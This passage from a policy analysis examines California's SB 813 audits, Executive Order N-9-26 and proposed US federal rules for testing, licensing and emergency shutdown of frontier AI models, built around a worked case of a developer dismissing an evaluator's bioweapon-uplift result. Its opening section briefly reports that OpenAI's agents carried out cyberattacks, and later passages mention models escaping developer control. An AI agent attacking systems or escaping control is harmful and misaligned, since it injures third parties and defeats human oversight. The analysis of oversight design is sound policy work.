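The audit must follow a standard identified under SB 813, but the agency has not yet identified one. The sentence does not expressly require the auditor to hold the state credential, so a registered auditor without it could perhaps produce a qualifying audit. In November 2026, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI could not have obtained a qualifying audit before those attacks.

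SB 813 does not create liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard. A plaintiff still has to show that the developer did something wrong under ordinary law.

### The stronger shield in earlier versions

The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers much more legal protection. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify models as safe. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had exercised reasonable care unless the plaintiff rebutted that presumption.

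Plaintiffs normally have to prove negligence anyway, so the presumption might have changed less than it seems. But it would have given a developer official grounds to claim it had been careful, and would probably have made weak cases easier to dismiss.

The certifying body would also have had to decertify a model that did not meet its requirements. The presumption applied only if the model held a certificate at the time of the injury, so the developer could have lost this legal benefit because of an outside body's unfavourable judgment.

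The version of 5 January 2026, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, no longer contained that scheme. It replaced the certifying bodies with verification organizations under a new state commission. By June, the bill provided for two kinds of standard, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. Verification organizations would have had to be able to verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain a level of risk that is appropriate". The enacted law requires only expertise in assessing risk. It has no commission, although GovBuddy's summary still describes one.

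| Version | Who assesses | Effect of a good result in a lawsuit | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Certifying body approved by the Attorney General | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Loss of the certificate and the presumption |
| January and June 2026 | Verification organization under a state commission | No special effect | No special effect |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Any auditor following an identified standard | Relevant, not conclusive | Relevant, not conclusive, since only the fact of an audit counts |

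The presumption would have given developers a much stronger reason to invite assessors in. But it would also have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by a badly certified model would have borne the consequences. The weaker wording seems safer while nobody knows how good the assessors will be.

### A good and a bad report in the worked case

Suppose the developer releases its model, a criminal uses it to help make a pathogen, and the victims sue for negligence.

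Before the release, the developer had hired a verification organization to audit its procedures against an identified standard. The auditor found that the release committee had considered the external evaluator's report, as the safety framework required. The developer can show the jury this finding as reasonable evidence of an orderly process. But the victims complain that the developer should not have dismissed a 25-point result, and an audit of procedures does little to rebut that. If the verification organization had repeated the trial with enough people and found almost no benefit, its report would be a far better defence, with or without SB 813.

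Even if the verification organization had tested the model and agreed with the evaluator, the developer could have released the model. SB 813 would not have required anyone to send the finding to the state, and if nobody had been harmed, the report might have had no legal effect.

After the attack, the same report could cost the developer a lot of money. If it formed part of a covered audit, the auditor would have to keep it for ten years, and the victims' lawyers could demand it before trial. They could use it to show that two outside organisations had warned the developer. Even if the judge did not accept the report as proof that the model was dangerous, it could be admissible to show what the developer knew. California juries can also award punitive damages against a defendant that consciously disregarded other people's safety, and an ignored warning is useful evidence of that.

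An unfavourable report may therefore help a plaintiff more than a favourable one helps the developer. This gives the developer a reason to act on unfavourable findings, but also to avoid seeking them. Its lawyers could commission a trial audit, claim that the result was privileged, and order the formal audit only if they expected a good report. A developer that never had an audit would face no penalty under SB 813, although a plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have had one. That argument would be stronger if competitors routinely had audits.

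The external evaluator's original trial is probably not an "audit" under SB 813, but the victims could still try to use it under the ordinary rules of evidence.

### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

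| Task | Deadline in the laws | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Recommend further changes to state law | None | 16 November 2026 |

The Mondaq summary gives two different dates for the register, May 2027 and December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives December, which is probably right. The ban on unregistered audits begins in January 2029, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

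The order also asked the agency to convene experts to consider tougher measures. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, these included requiring frontier companies to host a verification organization inside their labs for regular audits and evaluations. The experts were also to consider outside verification of the documents that developers file under SB 53, an emergency "kill switch" for models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to admit embedded evaluators voluntarily. The order could make state agencies work faster, but only the legislature could require such arrangements.

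### What authority evaluators would have under the November report

The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the state's emergency services office and outside experts. The report is dated 16 November 2026, and Newsom announced it two days later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House Chief Digital Officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

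The report recommends that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and assess developers continuously. These organizations would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings. Testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. The state could revoke the license of an organization that lacked independence or technical skill.

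These changes would go well beyond SB 813 by requiring developers to accept assessment and giving the regulator the results directly, possibly months before a release. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors, which could cover some of the external evaluators whom SB 53 leaves unprotected.

Evaluators would not gain the power to block a release. None of the three news accounts of the report mentions a requirement to place them on site, although continuous assessment might need it in practice. An on-site evaluator would see more and hear about problems sooner, but the developer could still overrule the evaluator unless the law provided otherwise.

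Only state officials could order an emergency shutdown, and only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

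In the worked case, the evaluator's result would reach the regulator without the developer's edits. The result probably would not justify an emergency shutdown, because success in a harmless laboratory exercise is weak evidence of an *imminent* catastrophe. The baseline standards would matter more. If the state used them to set a limit on how much help a model may give a novice, a verification organization could report that the model had crossed it. If they required only "adequate" testing and safeguards, the developer could argue, much as it does now, that its own judgment was adequate.

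The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", which does not include compulsory evaluation. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the progress on issues including independent evaluation.

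### Who should pay the assessors

SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still influence assessors by paying them all the same fee and rehiring only the lenient ones. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared this with the bond-rating business in an interview with Jefferson Public Radio. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Neither California law mentions a limit on how often a developer can switch assessors.

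Siegel-Singh favours a shared fund for evaluators, and Anthropic suggested pooled or government funding in a policy framework released in June 2026. A fund would do little about the evaluators' need for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that this need leaves them "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

The November report suggests that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. This would help more, since a developer could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Officials would need to know what each organisation was good at, and a poor match could produce a useless test of a dangerous model. The state would also need the power to make the developer cooperate with the chosen auditor.

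More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed a different remedy in a September 2026 letter. They urged developers to give several groups at once the same level of access as their own safety staff, and to let the evaluators keep full editorial control. A lenient evaluator would do less damage if two others had tested the same model. Siegel-Singh adds that evaluators should share their work so that others can judge its quality. Both ideas seem good, but testing each model several times would require more evaluators.

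### Whether California has enough auditors

Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet told legislators in a letter opposing AB 1405 that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". They said the field had no comprehensive standards, no robust rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. The bill, however, was meant to supply some of those rules. The Assembly committee instead concluded from the letter that legislators should first settle who may conduct audits and by what standards.

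The two laws do more to address the lack of rules than the shortage of qualified people. Registering an auditor does not give it the skills to run a biology trial, and a voluntary credential probably creates less demand for the work than the compulsory audit in Illinois. In their guidelines for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that proper evaluation takes specialists in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and should also examine the incentives inside AI companies. Few organisations could do all of that alone.

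Registration could also be expensive for auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state between $5 million and $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the lower figure and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. More auditors may well register, since the law covers audits of many kinds of AI, but even a fraction of that fee would be significant for a small nonprofit.

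To limit duplicated work, SB 813 requires the agency to let organisations reuse, where practicable, audits and assessments they prepared for similar rules elsewhere. If the agency identified the auditing standards used in Illinois as suitable, a developer might be able to cite its compulsory Illinois audit in a Californian lawsuit.

The Chamber of Commerce also objected that a commission of seven people could not know enough to set standards for every use of AI. The enacted law instead relies on working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers would prefer standards that are easy to meet. The rules on conflicts of interest involve a similar trade-off, because many of the people best qualified to assess a frontier lab have recently worked for or been paid by one. Stricter criteria will leave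 the agency with fewer assessors to choose from in 2027.

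## Proposals to require government approval before release

None of the European or American rules described so far requires a developer to get a public authority's approval before releasing a frontier model. Researchers and legislators have proposed such requirements since at least 2023, and members of Congress introduced or circulated several more in 2026. "Licensing" can describe very different arrangements, some of which leave the threshold judgment to the developer.

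### Four designs

A company needs a developer licence to train or sell any frontier model. The authority examines the company's staff, security and testing procedures, much as a banking regulator examines a new bank. A licensed company can still decide for itself whether each new model has crossed a threshold, unless its licence provides otherwise. An external finding therefore matters mostly when the authority is deciding whether to renew or revoke the licence.

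Under model approval, a developer needs permission for each release, as a drug company does for each medicine. The developer has to convince the authority that the model meets the threshold for release, so an external finding that merely creates doubt can be enough to prevent it.

Under a compulsory test without a veto, the developer must give its model to government testers, who report their findings. The developer still makes the threshold judgment and can release the model even if the report is alarming.

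A court-enforced ban forbids the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, without requiring permits or government tests. The developer decides whether its model poses such a risk and can be held liable if it is wrong. If the state sues, a judge has the final say, and an external finding becomes evidence. New York enacted a ban like this in December 2025 but replaced it before it took effect.

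| Design | Who makes the threshold judgment | What an unfavourable external finding can do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | The developer, within its licence conditions | Cost the developer its licence | A new company cannot start, but a licensed one carries on |
| Model approval | The authority | Stop the release | The model stays off the market |
| Compulsory test without a veto | The developer | Inform the developer and the government | Depends on whether the law sets a deadline for the test |
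| Court-enforced ban | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Serve as evidence | The model stays on the market |

Several bills from 2026 rely on emergency orders, which do not fit neatly into the table. Under these bills, a release is lawful until an official or a judge stops it, as it is under the European Commission's recall powers.

### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) sets out much of the case for early intervention. It argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities are hard to contain once they spread. If so, a regulator that can act only after release may act too late. The paper's proposed safety standards include outside scrutiny of models and risk assessments before deployment. It considers both licensing and an authority with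 enforcement powers as ways to make developers comply.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for an independent oversight body to license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The body would have had the power to audit applicants. The framework was a short outline and did not settle whether a licensed company could release a model that had performed badly in testing.

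California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess before release whether their models could cause or materially enable such harm. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an order against a developer that broke the rule.

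SB 1047 would also have required an annual outside audit from 2026. The audit would have covered compliance with the section that contained the ban, so an auditor might have had to consider whether a release had been unreasonably dangerous. This would have gone further than the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a developer kept its own promises.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the coverage threshold but a weaker argument against the ban itself, which the legislature could have extended to smaller models.

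### A test that a model can fail and still go on sale

Two years after calling for licences, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials including code, training data and model weights.

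Section 4(b) resembles a licensing rule in that it forbids anyone to deploy such a model without complying with subsection (a), with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Subsection (a) requires developers only to participate and hand over materials, so a developer that does both may release its model even if the test result is terrible.

The programme would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend safeguards, but the bill does not require the developer to adopt them. The testing would be classified, and the department would not have to publish the results, so the public might never learn that a model on sale had performed poorly in testing.

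The bill is less clear about timing, because it neither defines "participate" nor sets a deadline for the tests. The department could argue that a developer has not participated until the testing is finished, which would let the department delay a release by testing slowly. The developer could reply that the programme only has to "offer" testing, and that a developer has participated once it has enrolled and supplied what the department requested. Even on the department's reading, it could not refuse a release, though it would have considerable power to delay one.

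Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have meant the programme to prepare for stronger rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including certification procedures and licensing requirements informed by the test data. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A later Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn's office includes a title with almost identical section headings.

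### The federal bills of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 23 September 2026). Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute the advanced models the bill covers, and each model would need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could inspect models before release and order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

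An external finding would carry the most weight under this bill, because the department could withhold approval if it was not persuaded. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until the new agency exists. A legislator who wanted drug-style approval without the pause would need a different bill.

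Other members of Congress have focused on testing. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework, apparently OpenAI's federal blueprint, that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, before release. CAISI could not block the release, so a developer could ignore an unwelcome result. If CAISI missed its deadline, which understaffing could cause, the developer could release the model without a result.

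Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have discussed a power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give developers a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. This would put more of the burden on developers, but its effect would depend on what happened if the proof was inadequate.

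### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed 2026 proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It licenses assessors, not developers or models. Their June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act contained the same idea. CAISI would have licensed private verification organisations and received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also have required referrals to the authorities in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, and its requirements would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

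The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an auditor to check each year whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, as Illinois does. "Very large" developers would also need a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore judge the substance of the developer's decisions as well as the paperwork.

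Verifiers would have a right to access staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, they would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. But no clause expressly requires the developer to follow the verifier's recommendations.

A verifier that concluded that inadequate safeguards posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral and against any frontier developer, including those too small to need a verifier.

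The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, only the *risk* has to be imminent, so the Secretary could act even if the attack might be years away. A narrower reading fits the rest of the bill better, because the bill treats imminent risk as worse than an ordinary failure to control catastrophic risk. If every serious present risk counted as imminent, that distinction would largely disappear. A court might have to decide how close the harm must be.

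Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside assessment, so California and New York, for example, could not add a requirement that developers get approval before release.

### Anthropic's draft and other recent proposals

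Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let a judge decide whether to halt a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, registered evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

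Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The difference in procedure alone supports his comparison, because Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before a model is stopped, while under the FRONTIER Act the model is stopped first and the developer has to challenge the order.

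Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft bill requires only a risk of such harm, but a judge asked to halt a popular product might still want to know why it would cause harm on a scale that no disclosed incident has reached.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring describe the trigger as a catastrophic incident that an AI system has caused. An external warning before release would therefore not trigger that power.

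| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Nobody, on the strength of a bad result | Only if the developer refuses to take part |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Before release, by withholding approval |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to a court challenge | If it judges the model unsafe; details undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
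| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | If a listed risk is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After certain catastrophic incidents |

None of these proposals has become law. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

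Other legislators want to go further. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is moving to Congress, proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. Easier lawsuits could make warnings from external assessors more valuable as evidence, but only after someone had been hurt.

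### The worked case with a veto

This example assumes that the FRONTIER Act is in force and that the evaluator holds a federal licence. The developer needs a verifier only if, in the previous three years, it has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Three years at its present turnover of €2 billion a year would meet the revenue test, and the example assumes that it has also spent enough.

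| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier reports the 25-point result to the developer and the Commerce Department, and recommends stronger biology safeguards |
| 14 | The developer replies that the model has not crossed its threshold and that it will add nothing |
| 21 | The verifier gives its opinion that this response is inadequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the department a report that includes the opinion |

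The developer could release the model on any of these days. It would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to reply, but the bill does not expressly penalise it for rejecting the advice. The department could argue that answering "nothing" does not describe corrective actions, but even if it won, the developer might only have to write a better reply.

If the verifier considers the risk imminent, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can apply for a hearing at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time.

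At this point the Secretary applies the statute's test, so the developer's own threshold no longer matters. The Secretary could decide that success in a harmless laboratory exercise is too little evidence about weapons and decline to act. If the Secretary issued a final order, the court would review whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful, without deciding for itself which trial was better. Disobeying the order would cost the developer up to $10 million a day, more than its daily turnover.

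Requiring approval before release would change the result much more, because the developer would have to resolve the authority's doubts. Suppose the authority approved a model only if tests ruled out a rise of 15 percentage points on this exercise. The developer's trial would fail because its interval extends to 19 points. If the model truly gave no help, a new trial with about 90 people in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a 15-point rise. Running that trial would be a substantial but manageable burden for a company of this size.

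### The worked case without a veto

Under S. 2938, the developer must take part because its model took 3×10^26 operations to train. The developer gives the model's weights to the Department of Energy, which repeats the biology trial. In this example, the new trial again finds a rise of about 25 points, and the department's report recommends stronger safeguards.

The developer reads the report, repeats its complaint about the participants and releases the model. It has complied because it participated and supplied the materials. The government knows about the danger and could use the result to argue for a stricter law, but S. 2938 gives it no power to stop this release.

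If the developer had refused to hand over the weights, the release would have been unlawful. The fine would have been at least $1 million a day, about a sixth of the developer's daily turnover, for as long as the breach lasted. The bill sets no maximum fine.

### What the federal government has adopted

The federal government's actual arrangements are weaker than either design in the worked case. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises. The order asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Access is voluntary, so developers decide whether to submit a model and what to do about the results.

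An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days. According to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump postponed signing it after objections from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order as an important step.

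The testing framework behind the order was still secret in September, when a coalition of advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it. Keeping the tests secret may be sensible, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell whether an unfavourable result leads to anything more than a conversation.

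The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 promises independent auditors or evaluators, but it is not legally enforceable. If a signatory's auditor objected to a release, the accord would not oblige the company to wait, and the government could not sue the company for breaking the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged earlier that month to admit embedded evaluators, but the pledges give those evaluators only access, not authority over a release. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may give the pledges a little force in California. A company could break that ban if it sent its evaluators away and kept advertising them, but not if it openly ended the arrangement.

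The US government has shown that it can stop a model without a permit system. AFP and CNA report that it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Neither report gives the legal basis. The FRONTIER Act would require officials who order such a suspension because of a catastrophic risk to state their reasons in writing and justify a final order in court. Some developers may therefore see the bill as protection as well as a burden.

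### Whether the government could do the job

A government that can block releases needs people who understand the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a compulsory test by CAISI would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If the institute's count of roughly five frontier labs is right and each released a model every six weeks, CAISI would face about 43 evaluations a year. The $100 million proposed in the Great American AI Act would allow about $2.3 million for each, if CAISI spent nothing on its other duties. Cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues suggest that this would pay for a fairly serious test. CAISI could find it harder to hire enough biologists and security experts than to get the money.

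The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, proposes relying on private specialists. The Commerce Department would license them and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would do less routine testing, but the Secretary would still have to weigh a disputed trial in the cases that mattered most. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests instead that, with so few labs, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That seems right for the first few years, provided the government can pay enough to recruit the team.

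Even excellent staff would have to work with imperfect tests. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement on the key risks. An authority could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and official approval might make the public less careful. But a developer has to decide on the same uncertain evidence, and it also has a product to sell. The weakness of the tests is therefore a poor reason to prefer the developer's judgment, though it does justify making only modest claims about safety.

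### Capture, delay and the advantage to large companies

A regulator can become too friendly with the companies it oversees, especially if it depends on them for expertise. The cut from 90 days to 30 shows that industry can influence a review before it exists. The FRONTIER Act is meant to protect its verifiers from such influence by requiring independence from the AI industry and disclosure of funding. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

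But the developer would still choose its verifier, and people injured by a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. The Secretary is also a political appointee, who must consult the department's AI security chief but does not need that official's agreement. A president determined not to slow AI down could appoint someone who never issued an order. Model approval is more robust against such neglect, since a model cannot go on sale while the authority does nothing, but it is more vulnerable to an authority that approves everything.

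Requiring approval would also delay safe models. If a developer released a model every six weeks, two successors would be ready before a 90-day review ended. A 30-day review would fit between releases, but its roughly 21 business days are about what the EU code suggests for an ordinary evaluation and too few for a large human trial. An authority could use a short review for most models and extend it if the first tests raised concerns. Emergency orders avoid routine delay, but they leave a dangerous model available until someone notices the danger and acts.

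Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than their competitors, and might welcome a rule that kept newcomers out. S. 2938 is open to this objection because it has no revenue threshold, so a university that substantially modified a large open model could have to join the programme. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty and Anthropic's proposed rules apply only to companies with very large revenue or spending, so a startup would usually be exempt. They therefore face a version of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because a small company's model could be dangerous too. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the Secretary issue emergency orders against frontier developers of any size.

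### Whose evidence the authority would see

An approval system can also fail because the authority knows only what the developer tells it. One of the people who devised the verification model writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, that oversight relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. The writer is promoting a remedy, but the description fits the worked case. A trial as small as the developer's would miss a true rise from 15% to 30% about half the time, so an authority that treated "no significant effect" as proof of safety could approve a dangerous model.

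Drug regulators also rely heavily on companies' own trials, and they address this partly by setting standards for the trials and demanding the full data. An AI authority could likewise require a minimum number of participants, require testing on the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and make the developer submit every external result, including those it disputes. S. 2938 already gives the government a right to the model itself, and the FRONTIER Act sends the verifier's report straight to the department. If an approval law lacked such provisions, the developer could submit its own 5-point result, omit the evaluator's 25-point result, and receive permission from an authority unaware of the disagreement.
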